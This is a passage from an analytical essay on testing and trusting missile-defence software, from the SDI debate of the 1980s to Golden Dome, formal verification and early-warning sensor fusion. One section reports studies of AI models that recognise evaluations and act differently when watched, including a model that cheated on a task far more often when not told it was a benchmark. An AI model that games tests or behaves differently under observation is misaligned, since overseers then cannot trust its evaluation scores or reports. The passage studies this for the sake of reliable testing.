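- **Patriot.** There is no accredited model of the Patriot for the tests that DOT&E has in mind. DOT&E also lacks access to the Army's data on how Patriots have performed in Ukraine.
- **Debris.** Nobody has adequately validated the models of the debris that an interception leaves behind. In a large attack, sensors might have to find the remaining warheads among the pieces of those already hit. DOT&E recommends live intercepts against realistic targets to collect the missing measurements before the agency runs its official simulations.
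- **Large and difficult attacks.** Flight tests, ground tests and simulations have all covered too few of the countermeasures, kinds of electronic attack and numbers of missiles that a real attack might involve. DOT&E says that the agency often designs a flight test to demonstrate one new capability, at the expense of realism.
- **Cyber attack.** Testers have not yet tried a rigorous cyber attack on the whole system under realistic conditions, partly because of delays in other tests.

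The most serious gap may be that no simulation covers the whole system. The agency had been developing one, but removed its funding in fiscal 2024 and did not restore it in fiscal 2025. DOT&E says that the system's effectiveness "cannot be fully assessed" without such a simulation. Accurate separate models of a radar and an interceptor may still not show what happens when several radars report different tracks to several kinds of interceptor at once.

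A later budget may fill part of this gap. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2024) criticised the agency for planning major decisions about its next long-range interceptor with simulations that did not fully represent how crews would use it. The Pentagon rejected four of the report's five recommendations but later took steps that satisfied GAO on all of them. The agency's fiscal 2027 budget request included a new digital simulation for testing how the interceptor works with other systems, and roughly tripled the money sought for modelling over five years, adding about $100 million a year. It is unclear whether the new simulation will cover the whole defence, as the cancelled one would have.

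Some of the shortfall therefore comes from money and management, which the Pentagon can change. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) supports this view. It compared Pentagon policy with the practice of leading companies, which test a product repeatedly as they design it and use "digital twins", simulations of a particular product. It found that the policies for most major weapons largely lacked these practices. The Pentagon and the military services fully or partly accepted 12 of GAO's 13 recommendations. An advocate can reasonably say that critics are judging simulation by the Pentagon's use of it, which has not been very good.

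### Learning from combat

The advocates' strongest evidence from DOT&E concerns real combat. During fiscal 2025 the Missile Defense Agency analysed its systems' performance in actual attacks, including those in the 12-day war between Iran and Israel. DOT&E calls the analysis "highly valuable" for assessing performance, improving software and tactics, and finding features that the test programme should include. The agency also updated the software of THAAD, which intercepts short- to intermediate-range missiles, in response to real events.

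In combat, unlike in most range tests, an enemy chooses the weapons, the timing and the number of missiles. If a simulation of an Iranian attack predicts the wrong number of interceptions, engineers learn that the model is wrong about something and can look for the cause. After several such corrections, they would have good reason to trust it more, much as advocates of refinement argue.

But the attacks involved missiles with much shorter ranges than intercontinental ones. They are good evidence about THAAD, Aegis, Patriot and the networks that connect them, but much weaker evidence about whether an interceptor from Alaska could find a warhead among Russian decoys in space. DOT&E also notes that the THAAD updates still need proper operational testing, so even fixes based on combat experience have to be checked.

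Some of the most useful discoveries are less dramatic. Before one ground test campaign in 2025, the agency held a rehearsal to look for problems in connecting its increasingly complex models and equipment, and found many before formal testing began. None of these problems had to cause an incident to be found, which is the benefit claimed in premise 3.

### Golden Dome's first tests

Golden Dome held its first two large tests in 2026, one of them in June at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. According to DefenseScoop, Lieutenant General Gibson said the tests were meant to validate software and new links between sensors and weapons. They covered larger areas than any earlier tests. The programme's office plans bigger and more complex tests over the following year if Congress funds them.

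Starting with the links makes sense, because General Guetlein considers bringing the parts together the hardest job, and tests of this sort are good at finding faults in the links. However, two perfect trials would put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 78 per cent. Each test presumably included many separate checks, so the evidence may be much better than that, but the office has not published how many checks there were or how many the system failed.

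A contest to build interceptor satellites has produced clearer results. In December 2026, Interfax-Ukraine's *Пентагон виключив SpaceX із проєкту розробки супутників-перехоплювачів*, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Pentagon had dropped SpaceX and two other companies from the group developing software to manage the satellites, and two companies from the group working on how to launch the interceptors. The dropped companies had fallen short in a first stage that included tests of basic software and propulsion. All twelve contractors had reportedly passed ground tests by August, so the first stage seems to have been more demanding than those tests.

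This is a good sign for the programme's testing, because a test that everyone passes does not help in choosing between designs, but it does not show how safe the remaining designs are. The Space Force is also judging the companies on cost and speed, and an interceptor that performs well in a component test could still behave badly as one of thousands in orbit.

### Who checks the tests

The quality of a test depends partly on whether someone independent can examine it. DOT&E staff observed five of the 22 missile defence events in fiscal 2025. They could study data from the other 17, but for those they relied more on what other people had recorded.

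In May 2025 the defense secretary ordered DOT&E to cut its staff and drop functions that the law did not require or that others already performed. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the order cut the office's authorised civilian posts from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, before they rose to 45 by January 2026. In the group responsible for space and strategic weapons, posts fell from 14 to 3, then rose to 9. The number of weapon programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, although GAO says several factors contributed.

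GAO found that the changes simplified some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing. Staff told the auditors that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that the military was now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. A halted support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

These cuts make the evidence for premise 3 harder to interpret. If DOT&E's next few annual reports list fewer gaps, the agency may have closed them, or the office may have had too few people to find them. Advocates of better simulation have a strong reason to want those posts restored, because independent checking gives outsiders grounds to trust a successful simulation as evidence.

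### Whether a program can recognise a test

The argument about simulating a missile attack dates from the 1980s, when critics such as the computer scientist David Parnas argued that nobody could test the software for Reagan's missile shield adequately before a war. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* (1989) replied that simulation was especially well suited to testing it, because "a program cannot tell" whether its inputs come from a real attack or from a device that imitates one.

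This is correct for ordinary software. If the artificial signals are identical to the real ones and arrive with the same timing, the program will process them in the same way, which is why hardware-in-the-loop tests are useful. But engineers still have to make the signals identical, and the Heritage paper also says that physical experiments should verify the simulations. The dispute is mostly about how far those experiments can go.

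The paper also argues that the critics apply a double standard, since the United States has never launched a full nuclear attack to test its missiles. This is a fair point about certainty, but nuclear missiles can deter an enemy who thinks that enough of them might work. A shield has to stop incoming warheads, so doubts about its performance matter more to the people it is meant to protect.

Language models have made the Heritage claim less secure. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six OpenAI models behaved in safety tests and in similar real work. It recorded whether the models respected something like a warning that they came across during long tasks. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being evaluated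 in 57 to 84 per cent of test cases, depending on the model, and in 5 to 24 per cent of cases in real work.

All six of these models did worse in the tests, by 10 to 37 percentage points, whereas the usual worry is that a model will behave better when it recognises a test. Their guesses about the test's purpose seem to explain much of the difference. A model succeeded 61 per cent of the time when it correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 23 per cent of the time when it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions and so treated the warning as a trick.

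Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Telling them only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the right purpose or a wrong one changed the results substantially, in opposite directions. The tests matched real work only approximately, and the sample was small, with six models from one company.

There is also some evidence of the more familiar problem. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to one task saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7 per cent of attempts with the line and 34 per cent without it. The previous version's rate hardly changed, falling from 57 to 53 per cent. This was a quick experiment on one artificial task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

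The companies and governments that test these models take the problem seriously. Anthropic has acknowledged that its models may recognise evaluations more often than researchers realise, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (September 2026). Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, described in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), indicate that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

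These findings matter for strategic defence if a language model is part of the system, for example to summarise intelligence for a commander. In an exercise, the model might detect that the place names are invented or that the reports are unusually tidy, and produce a more cautious summary than it would in a war. It might also misclassify the purpose of the exercise and produce a worse summary. In either case, its score in the exercise would not reliably predict its behaviour in a crisis.

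The findings do not apply to a radar classifier, which labels objects without reasoning about why it received the data. Unrealistic simulated objects can still inflate its score, but engineers can check for this by comparing simulated measurements with real ones.

Human crews have always been able to recognise an exercise, usually because someone has told them. Not telling them would make their reactions more realistic, but the unannounced drill in Hawaii shows how dangerous that can be. Engineers can at least hide a test from a language model more safely, by running a copy disconnected from the live network.

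OpenAI could measure the difference between tests and real work because it had records of both. A military could do the same for routine intelligence summaries. But it has no records of summaries written during a nuclear attack, so it would have to assume that the difference would be about the same then, when it would matter most.

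## Whether software can be trusted before its first real use

Ordinary software also becomes reliable through real use. Most programs contain errors at first, and programmers fix them as users run into them. But the software for a defence against a large missile attack would have to work in its first battle. In the 1980s, computer scientists argued about whether anyone could have good reason to trust such software beforehand. Their argument matters again because AI has changed how people write and check programs.

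The debate began with the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the missile defence programme that President Reagan proposed in 1983. On 28 June 1985 David Parnas resigned from the Pentagon panel studying its computing. He had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years and had not previously objected to defence research. With his resignation letter he sent eight short essays, which were published together as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985).

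### Parnas's case

Parnas began by distinguishing software from most other engineering. A slightly heavier lorry bends a bridge slightly more, so engineers can test a few loads and trust the values in between. But a program can handle one input correctly and fail completely on a slightly different one. At NORAD in 1980, a few wrong digits turned a routine message into a report of incoming missiles.

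This applies to all software. Parnas then gave six reasons why software for SDI would be especially hard to trust:

1. Nobody can know for certain before the battle how the enemy's missiles and decoys will behave.
2. The attacker will destroy or jam some of the computers, sensors and links, and nobody can predict which.
3. Nobody can test the system under realistic conditions before a war.
4. The battle will last 30 to 90 minutes, which leaves no time to repair the program and little time for people to intervene.
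5. The computers must meet strict deadlines, but their workload depends on the attack, so nobody can calculate the worst case in advance.
6. The system will connect many sensors and weapons, each with large programs of its own that people will go on changing separately.

Each of these takes away something programmers usually rely on. The Navy flew programmers out to its ships by helicopter to correct software, and trucks that carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. Parnas also knew of programs that kept working after some of their parts failed, but only where experience had shown which failures to expect, the failures were rare and independent, the computers had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm. An enemy would try to cause many failures at once.

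Parnas concluded that the United States would "never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded". On this view, the software might work, but nobody could have enough evidence to expect it to. He added that he could not build the system even with unlimited resources, and that he did not expect 20 years of research to change this.

### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought the critics were presenting a political opinion as science. In *Statement on SDI*, a draft from August 1985, he wrote that "there is no basis in computer science" for inherent limits on how reliable software can be, and that no principle rules out 10 million or even 100 million correct lines of code.

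McCarthy was right about this, and none of Parnas's six reasons is a theorem. But a program could be correct without anyone being able to show it, so McCarthy also had to explain where confidence in the software would come from. His *Computing for SDI* (1985), a set of drafts from July, proposes two methods. Engineers could test the software in simulated conditions harsher than they expected in a real war, and they could prove parts of it correct mathematically and have a computer check the proofs. He accepted that this might take great effort and a long time.

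McCarthy also saw that the second method depends partly on the first. To prove that a program will cope with its surroundings, engineers need a description of those surroundings that a computer can use, including how the enemy's missiles might behave. Parnas thought nobody would have that information. McCarthy answered that the programs would have to adapt to errors in the description.

His main example was AT&T's telephone switching software. In July he put its length at about 10 million instructions, and in August at close to 50 million lines. He said it had worked when AT&T turned it on, although nobody had tested it from end to end. But some of the people who designed and maintained AT&T's switching systems later told Congress in writing that new equipment rarely worked reliably when it first joined the network, and that new software had about one error in every 1,000 lines. At that rate,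 a program of 10 million lines would start with about 10,000 errors.

Both accounts could be true. A telephone network can work tolerably with thousands of errors because most of them affect few callers, and engineers can route calls around a failed exchange while they repair it. People can make a huge program dependable, but in this case they had years of ordinary calls to learn from.

McCarthy also made the good point that nobody could know what the software had to do until the Pentagon had chosen its sensors and weapons. In a later draft of *Statement on SDI*, from December, he proposed a survey of earlier large systems to find what share of their failures, delays and extra costs came from software. His impression from newspapers was that hardware caused far more trouble. He admitted that he had not done the survey, though it would have been more useful than another exchange of opinions.

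### The Eastport group's design

The Eastport Study Group, the panel that Parnas had left, published its *Summer Study 1985* in December of that year. The group agreed with Parnas that the software would contain errors, and thought it unrealistic to wait for a breakthrough that would produce 10 million error-free lines. It still considered the software feasible within several years, provided that SDI chose a design that kept the software simple.

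The contractors whose plans the group saw had instead designed the sensors and weapons first and treated the software as an addition that would cost less than 5 per cent of the total.

The Eastport group preferred to divide the defence into small battle groups that could each fight using their own data. Without close coordination between the groups, two interceptors might chase the same missile, but in preliminary simulations of the boost phase, weapon platforms that chose their targets independently needed only about 20 per cent more shots. Engineers could then test one battle group and infer how the others would perform. The United States already reasons this way about its nuclear missiles. If a type of missile hits its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can expect about four in five to do so in a war, because a fault in one missile does not usually cause a fault in another.

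Suppose a defence has 20 battle groups, each with a 10 per cent chance of failing (the figures are invented). If the failures are independent, the chance that at least 18 groups fail is less than one in a thousand trillion. Now suppose all 20 run the same program, which has a 10 per cent chance of containing an error that the attack will trigger in every group. The defence loses 10 per cent of its groups on average in both cases, but in the second it has a 10 per cent chance of losing all of them.

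Dividing the system therefore helps much less if every part runs the same software. The Eastport group recommended using different suppliers and designs, so that an error in one would be unlikely to appear in the others. It also wanted researchers to study whether separate programming teams tend to make the same mistakes.

Some coordination would remain. Software would have to compare the paths of all the warheads while they were still in space, so that no city faced too many to stop at the end of their flight. The group acknowledged that this software would be difficult to test directly and that engineers would have to rely on simulation.

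Golden Dome is meant to connect all its sensors and interceptors, which seems to depart from this advice. The connections should let it use fewer interceptors, but they could also spread an error further. The Eastport group suggested a compromise in which each battle group uses information from the others if it arrives but can fight without it. The Pentagon has not published enough about Golden Dome to show whether its interceptors could do this.

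### The 1988 assessment

Congress asked its Office of Technology Assessment whether the software was feasible. Parnas and Charles Seitz, a member of the Eastport group, both sat on the advisory panel for the office's report, *SDI* (1988). The office found "a significant probability", meaning "one large enough to take seriously", that the defence "would suffer a catastrophic failure" the "first (and presumably only) time" it was used in a real war.

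The office defined a catastrophic failure as a fall to 10 per cent or less of the expected performance. A system designed to destroy 10,000 warheads would fail catastrophically if it stopped only 1,000. The office said the 10 per cent line was arbitrary and did not put a number on the "significant probability".

It based the finding on a comparison with large systems that people already trusted. The first two columns below give the office's own answers, and the last column applies the same list to Golden Dome.

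| What dependable systems tend to have | Telephone network | SDI in 1988 | Golden Dome in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and heavy use | Yes | No | Some parts, against shorter-range missiles |
| Predictable surroundings | Yes | No | No |
| Low cost of a failure | Yes | No | No |
| Stable requirements | Yes | No | No |
| Well-understood predecessors | Yes | No | Yes on the ground, no for interceptors in orbit |
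| Simple design | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Disciplined development | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |

Golden Dome compares somewhat better than SDI did, mainly because Aegis, Patriot and THAAD have been used against missiles in combat since then. The comparison also helps explain why the unstable requirements worried the office. Each new Soviet countermeasure would force programmers to change the software, so the Soviet Union would partly control how often they did so. After enough changes, repairs to a large program tend to introduce more errors than they remove.

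Safeguards against failure can themselves cause failures. During an early attempt to launch the space shuttle, four computers ran identical software and a fifth ran a different program as a backup. The backup could not synchronise with the other four, and NASA had to postpone the launch 20 minutes before lift-off.

The SDI organisation replied that its software problems were manageable and that adequate testing would be possible. It pointed out that the military had deployed the Minuteman missile and Aegis without testing either system completely. The Eastport group's point about independence weakens the Minuteman example, since one faulty missile leaves the others working. Aegis is a better precedent, but a navy can correct the Aegis software between battles.

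Another reply was that a shield could be useful without being trustworthy. Soviet planners could not be sure that it would fail, and McCarthy had already argued that an imperfect defence could deter an attack. The office accepted that a president and Congress might reasonably deploy the system for this purpose, although its value as a deterrent would be no reason to expect it to work.

The office's figures also support McCarthy's complaint that nobody had fully explored the available methods. Of the roughly $276 million that SDI had committed to battle management by June 1987, about 28 per cent was for simulation and only 2 per cent for mathematical proof of software.

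The United States never deployed the full SDI system, so neither side's prediction was tested in battle. Wordyard (2007) judged, after the 20 years in Parnas's prediction had passed, that he had been right. Nobody had built the system, as he predicted, but nobody had spent those years making a full attempt.

### What machine-checked proof has changed

Formal verification means mathematical proof, checked by computer, that a program meets a written specification. It is attractive because a proof can cover every possible input, while a test covers only one. The Office of Technology Assessment cites a calculation that testing every possible addition on an eight-digit calculator, at one sum a second, would take about 1.3 billion years.

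In 1985 Parnas had seen proofs only for programs of "well under 500 lines", which performed neatly defined mathematical tasks. Researchers have since verified much larger programs. In 2005, the last year his forecast covered, they produced CompCert, a compiler, which translates what programmers write into instructions for a machine. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes it as one of the first major successes in verifying software on a large scale. Researchers later verified seL4, the core of an operating system, which had 8,700 lines of code. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the proof was 200,000 lines long and took 20 person-years.

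At that price, few organisations could afford to prove much. AI has now made proofs far cheaper. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs it found. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* proposes programs of up to 200,000 lines as small targets for verification, 400 times the size Parnas had in mind in 1985.

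Parnas also distrusted long proofs, because mathematicians had published many that contained mistakes. The first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages and took months to verify, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. A proof checker, which is a small program that people have verified, removes most of the difficulty of checking. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it does not matter if an AI invents nonsense while writing a proof, because the checker will reject the result and the AI can try again.

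These changes fulfil much of McCarthy's promise that mathematical methods would improve. They also go well beyond what Parnas expected of "automatic programming", which he thought was just a flattering name for writing in a more convenient language. AI now writes a great deal of software from instructions in plain English. But Parnas also objected that nobody had the information to write instructions for SDI that they could trust.

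One of the 123 libraries is for programs that run on RISC-V chips. Its proof shows that certain test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, as long as they do only one thing at a time. That guarantee is valuable, and no amount of testing could provide it. It is also easy to specify, because nearly every program should avoid memory errors. But it does not show that a program gives the right answer, and it does not cover programs that do many things at once, as a battle management system must.

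### Proved and still wrong

The Patriot's clock shows how much depends on the specification. If engineers had tried to prove, before the Gulf War, that the software never mismeasured the time between two radar pulses by more than a thousandth of a second, they would have failed, because the partly corrected software exceeded that error within 18 minutes of starting. They would probably have found the places where programmers had forgotten the new time conversion, and the 28 soldiers killed at Dhahran might have lived.

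Suppose they had instead specified that, for the first 12 hours of running, the software must look for the Scud in a region that contains it. This would have seemed reasonable to officials who assumed that nobody ran a Patriot for longer. The faulty software met this specification, since tracking failed only after about 20 hours. Engineers could have proved that it did and confirmed the proof by computer, and the battery would still have failed after 100 hours.

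Engineers could have avoided that mistake by asking the crews how long they ran their Patriots. An enemy's plans are much harder to find out. Suppose that when objects re-enter the thin upper air, a country's light decoys slow down by more than 5 metres per second every second, while its heavy warheads slow by less than 1. Engineers write a specification for a program that receives this measurement, *d*:

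- If *d* is less than 3, assign an interceptor.
- If *d* is 3 or more, ignore the object.

The program needs only one line, which compares *d* with 3. The proof has two cases, one for each part of the specification, and covers every possible value of *d*. The enemy then fits each warhead with a light inflatable collar, so that it slows by 4 instead of less than 1. The program now ignores every warhead, even though the proof is still valid.

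The engineers would prefer to prove that the program assigns an interceptor to every warhead. But the program receives only *d*, so they would have to assume that every warhead slows by less than 3. The proof would then show that the program works if that assumption is true, which would depend on the enemy.

Writing the assumption down is still useful. Intelligence analysts then know what to look for and testers know what to vary, whereas in ordinary code the assumption might be hidden in a number nobody remembers choosing. But a proof cannot make the assumption true. Frederick Brooks, a computer scientist quoted by the Office of Technology Assessment, considered producing a complete and consistent specification the hardest part of the software task.

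Specifications also go wrong when there is no enemy. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes an effort to verify the mathematics behind a system called VEIL. A mistake in the definitions that everyone had agreed to trust made one theorem weaker than the company intended. Claude proved the stronger version anyway, and the project also exposed a real bug. The company found most of the problems only after it built a tool to help people review the work.

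### Why a learned classifier is harder to specify

If a language model writes the program that assigns interceptors, the result is ordinary code, and engineers can prove properties of it without knowing how the model works. A learned classifier that sorts warheads from decoys is harder to verify, because nobody can write down the right answer for every input.

A program that lists incoming missiles in order of arrival must include exactly the missiles that went in, and none may arrive earlier than the one listed before it. For a learned classifier, the obvious specification is that it must answer "warhead" when an image shows a warhead. To check this, a computer would need a definition of which patterns of pixels show a warhead, and an engineer who could write that definition would not need a learned classifier.

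Engineers have labelled examples for a classifier, not a complete specification. A set of 100,000 examples gives the right answer for 100,000 images, but there are about 10²⁴¹ possible infrared images of even 10 by 10 pixels with 256 levels of brightness. Nobody has specified how the classifier should label the rest.

Engineers can still prove some useful things about a classifier. They might show that changing the brightness of every pixel in a particular image by up to 1 per cent never changes its answer, so some sensor noise would not affect it. The proof would not show that the original answer was right, and a disguised warhead could differ from the examples by much more than 1 per cent. If the disguise made a warhead look exactly like a decoy, no classifier could identify both correctly.

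Parnas's essay on AI was about older programs that copied rules of thumb from human experts. He objected that the rules were incomplete and inconsistent, and that programmers kept adding new ones when the old ones failed. "One never knows when the program will fail," he wrote. Modern classifiers learn from data, so his criticism of experts' rules does not apply to them, but his worry about unpredictable failure still does. He also asked whether any human could reliably tell warheads from decoys in flight. Engineers can now partly avoid that problem by using data from test flights, where they know what each object is because they launched it, but they cannot do this for an enemy's secret decoys.

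### Parnas's six reasons today

The reasons about deadlines and separate changes have weakened most. Computers are far faster than in 1985, so a defence can have ample spare capacity, although an attacker can still add objects until the computers fall behind. When one contractor changes a program, AI can help repeat the proofs that it still works with the other programs. This would be especially useful for Golden Dome, which has many parts to connect.

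The lack of time for repairs is also less of an obstacle than it was. An AI might find an error and write a correction within minutes, and a network could deliver it in much less than the ten days that the Patriot's corrected software took to reach Dhahran. But a person or program would first have to notice the error during the battle. Nobody would have time to test the correction, and a bad one would spread just as quickly.

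Engineers can also prove that a system will tolerate some damage. For example, they could prove that a network of ten computers keeps working after losing any three. But they would have to choose that number in advance, and the enemy might destroy four.

Parnas's first and third reasons are the strongest today. Nobody can fully specify an attack that an enemy is still designing, and the Pentagon's testers still find that its simulated missiles lag behind the real ones. A realistic test of the whole system is still impossible without a war.

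Some of the most important safety rules do not require predicting the enemy. Engineers could try to prove that test data can never reach the live warning display, that a routine message can never turn into an attack report, or that no program can send a launch order by itself. The first two rules would have addressed the NORAD alarms of 1979 and 1980 if the specification had covered faulty chips and careless operators. They would not have helped Petrov in 1983, because the satellite had detected a real flash. To rule out that false alarm, engineers would have had to specify in advance every harmless event that could look like a launch.

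## What to believe when sensors disagree

A second sensor can expose a false alarm that nobody foresaw. Sunlight on a cloud may look like a missile's plume to an infrared satellite, but the cloud does not return a missile's radar echo. When the radar and the satellite disagree, someone has to decide which to believe.

Sensors conflict when their reports about the same event cannot all be true. For example, a satellite might report missiles rising from Montana while a working radar on their route detects nothing when they should be passing.

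Sensor disagreement is easy to confuse with noise or a gap in coverage. Noise is background variation that resembles a signal. US Strategic Command's instruction on missile warning, which Hayes (2026) examined in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, gives the aurora, solar glare and interference as examples. Engineers can filter noise or raise the detection threshold. A gap in coverage means that a sensor could not have detected the event, perhaps because the missile was still below the radar's horizon, so the lack of a detection is no evidence either way.

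Sensors can also agree on a fact whose meaning is unclear. If they correctly report a rocket over the Norwegian Sea, another radar will only confirm that the rocket is there, but leaders need to know who launched it and why.

### Two kinds of sensor

The main American safeguard, called dual phenomenology, requires two different sources of information to confirm an incoming ballistic missile before the United States launches a retaliatory strike (Richter and Tom, 2026, *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*). The sources are mainly infrared satellites and ground radars.

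Satellites detect the launch first, and radars track the missile independently once it rises above their horizon. According to Sankaran, NORAD then assesses both sets of data in light of current intelligence and passes its conclusion up the chain of command.

The sensors have to work on different physical principles, because two of the same kind can make the same mistake. American infrared satellites watch some areas in pairs, from different angles, which helps to locate a missile in three dimensions. But Hayes notes that these satellites detect aircraft afterburners as well as rockets. Both satellites in a pair could therefore mistake the same afterburner for a missile. A radar could show that the object was not following a missile's path.

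The United States already had warning radars when it was considering infrared satellites. According to The Space Review, one attraction of the satellites was that they could check the radars, protecting against both surprise attacks and false alarms.

No single rule can fully protect against both missed attacks and false alarms. Suppose the satellite would detect 99 per cent of attacks and the radar 95 per cent. If they fail independently, a country that requires both to confirm an attack would lack at least one confirmation in about 6 per cent of real attacks. If it acted on either report instead, it would miss almost no attacks but would also act on every false alarm from either sensor.

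Dual phenomenology also works better against ballistic missiles than against other weapons. Cruise missiles and bombers give off much less heat, so the satellites may never detect them.

### Sunlight over Montana

During the Soviet false alarm of September 1983, the second kind of sensor could not yet help. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reconstructs the satellite's view. Cosmos 1382 was almost 32,000 kilometres above northern Europe and viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, across the Arctic. Soviet designers had chosen that angle so that sunlight reflected from the ground would pass through a lot of air, which would absorb much of it.

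That night the Sun, the satellite and Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana were almost exactly in line. High clouds over the base probably reflected sunlight to the satellite, as they were above most of the air that would have absorbed it. As different clouds caught the light, the computer reported five launches, one after another.

This explanation is partly a guess, but it fits what the Soviet Union did next. In 1984 it apparently began keeping a satellite over the eastern Atlantic as a backup, so that at least one of two very different views would always be free of reflections. Engineers later changed the hardware and software to filter out such events. Advocates of refinement can fairly claim this as a success, although the original fault came from a viewing angle that engineers had chosen to reduce unwanted light.

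The Soviet radars could give at most about 15 minutes' warning, and the satellites were meant to extend this to about 30. The radars therefore could not detect a missile during roughly the first half of its flight, and a lack of radar detections in that period did not rule out an attack. Physics Today reports that the radars showed nothing unusual, but they would have detected real missiles only some minutes later.

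Petrov had to judge the warning before the lack of radar confirmation meant much. He relied on his distrust of the new satellites and his belief that nobody would start a war with only five missiles. That belief could have been wrong, for example if the United States had planned to begin with a few missiles aimed at the Soviet warning system.

### A research rocket from Norway

On 25 January 1995, the Russian radar station at Olenegorsk detected what appeared to be a four-stage missile off the north coast of Norway. Its altitude and the distance it travelled resembled those of an American submarine-launched Trident II, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022).

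The radar correctly detected a large rocket in flight, but the rocket was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. According to one account collected in Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020), the scientists had notified more than 30 countries, including Russia, but nobody had passed the notice to the radar operators.

According to other accounts in the same collection, a single missile could be alarming because Russian officers thought an American attack might begin with one high-altitude nuclear explosion, which would temporarily blind their radars. Postol (2022), one of the three who studied the 1983 alarm, explains that X-rays from the explosion ionise the air at a height of 60 to 80 kilometres, and this layer absorbs the radar's signal. The radar might then fail to detect the missiles that followed.

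Opinions differ on how close this came to disaster. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called it "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Pavel Podvig, another of the three, rated it 3 out of 10. He doubts that the alarm reached President Yeltsin that day, and says that Russia's standard procedure is to wait for nuclear explosions on its territory. Podvig's view seems more convincing because it draws on people who knew how the system worked. Much of the alarming version depends on Yeltsin's claim that he used his nuclear briefcase, and he had political reasons to say so.

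A more accurate radar would have made little difference. A program that compared each new track with a list of announced launches might have identified the rocket almost at once, but only if somebody had entered Norway's launch notice.

### How much a silent radar should reassure

Suppose a satellite reports an attack and a radar that should be able to detect it reports nothing. Assume that:

- The satellite reports an attack 99 per cent of the time if there is one, and 0.1 per cent of the time if there is not.
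- The radar reports nothing 5 per cent of the time if there is an attack, and 99.9 per cent of the time if there is not.

The satellite's report is 990 times as likely during an attack as without one (0.99 ÷ 0.001). The radar's silence is about a twentieth as likely during an attack as without one (0.05 ÷ 0.999). If the two sensors err independently, the combined evidence multiplies the odds of an attack by about 50 (990 ÷ 20).

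The chance of an attack still depends on how likely one was beforehand, as it did for a single detector. If the chance was 1 in 100,000, it rises to about 0.05 per cent. If it was 1 in 100, as it might be in a severe crisis, the odds go from 1:99 to about 50:99, or a chance of about a third.

Now suppose the enemy may have blinded the radar, so that it would be silent in 50 per cent of real attacks. Its silence then only halves the odds, and the chance of an attack in the crisis becomes about 83 per cent. The table adds two other situations, in all of which the satellite has reported an attack:

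| Radar | Chance of attack if it was 1 in 100,000 | Chance of attack if it was 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot yet detect the missile | 1% | 91% |
| Silent and probably working | 0.05% | 33% |
| Silent and possibly blinded | 0.5% | 83% |
| Also reports an attack | 90% | 99.99% |

The first two rows show the value of waiting. In a crisis, the probability of an attack is 91 per cent based on the satellite's report alone. If a working radar still has not detected anything a few minutes later, the probability falls to 33 per cent.

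The last row shows why the United States wants two confirmations. Even if an attack was very unlikely beforehand, its probability is 90 per cent after two independent reports, but only 1 per cent after one.

The difference between 33 and 83 per cent comes entirely from an assumption about how often an enemy would succeed in blinding the radar. Neither sensor can measure that rate, or how likely an attack was before the readings came in, so two competent analysts could look at the same screens and disagree about whether an attack was probable.

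Engineers can reduce the disagreement by monitoring the radar itself. If the crew know that it is blind, they can treat its lack of detections as a gap in coverage. The United States also has sensors in orbit that detect nuclear explosions, so it would probably notice an explosion big enough to blind a radar. It would be much harder to notice that an enemy had secretly altered the radar's software so that it seemed to be working normally.

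Coarse status reports can mislead too. Under the instruction Hayes describes, a type of sensor counts as "green" if it covers at least 75 per cent of the area from which a threat might come. Suppose the radar covers exactly 75 per cent, a missile is equally likely to cross any part of the area, and nobody checks where the gap is. The radar would miss about 29 per cent of real attacks instead of 5 per cent, and the 33 per cent in the table would rise to about 74 per cent.

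### When both sensors make the same mistake

The calculation assumed that the two sensors err independently. If each gives a false report once in 1,000 checks, both do so together only once in a million. Even a few common-cause failures, in which one fault or event defeats several supposedly separate safeguards, raise this rate a great deal.

Suppose 5 per cent of each sensor's errors have a cause that affects both. The rate of joint errors is then:

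0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051.

The two sensors give a false alarm together about 51 times in a million, which is 51 times the rate for independent sensors. Nearly all of these joint false alarms come from shared errors. If satellite and radar both report an attack that was 1 in 100,000 likely beforehand, the chance that it is real is about 16 per cent, compared with 90 per cent if the sensors were independent.

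Adding a third sensor with the same shared weakness would only lower the rate from about 51 in a million to 50. Halving the proportion of shared errors would nearly halve the rate, so engineers may gain more from keeping two sensors separate than from buying another.

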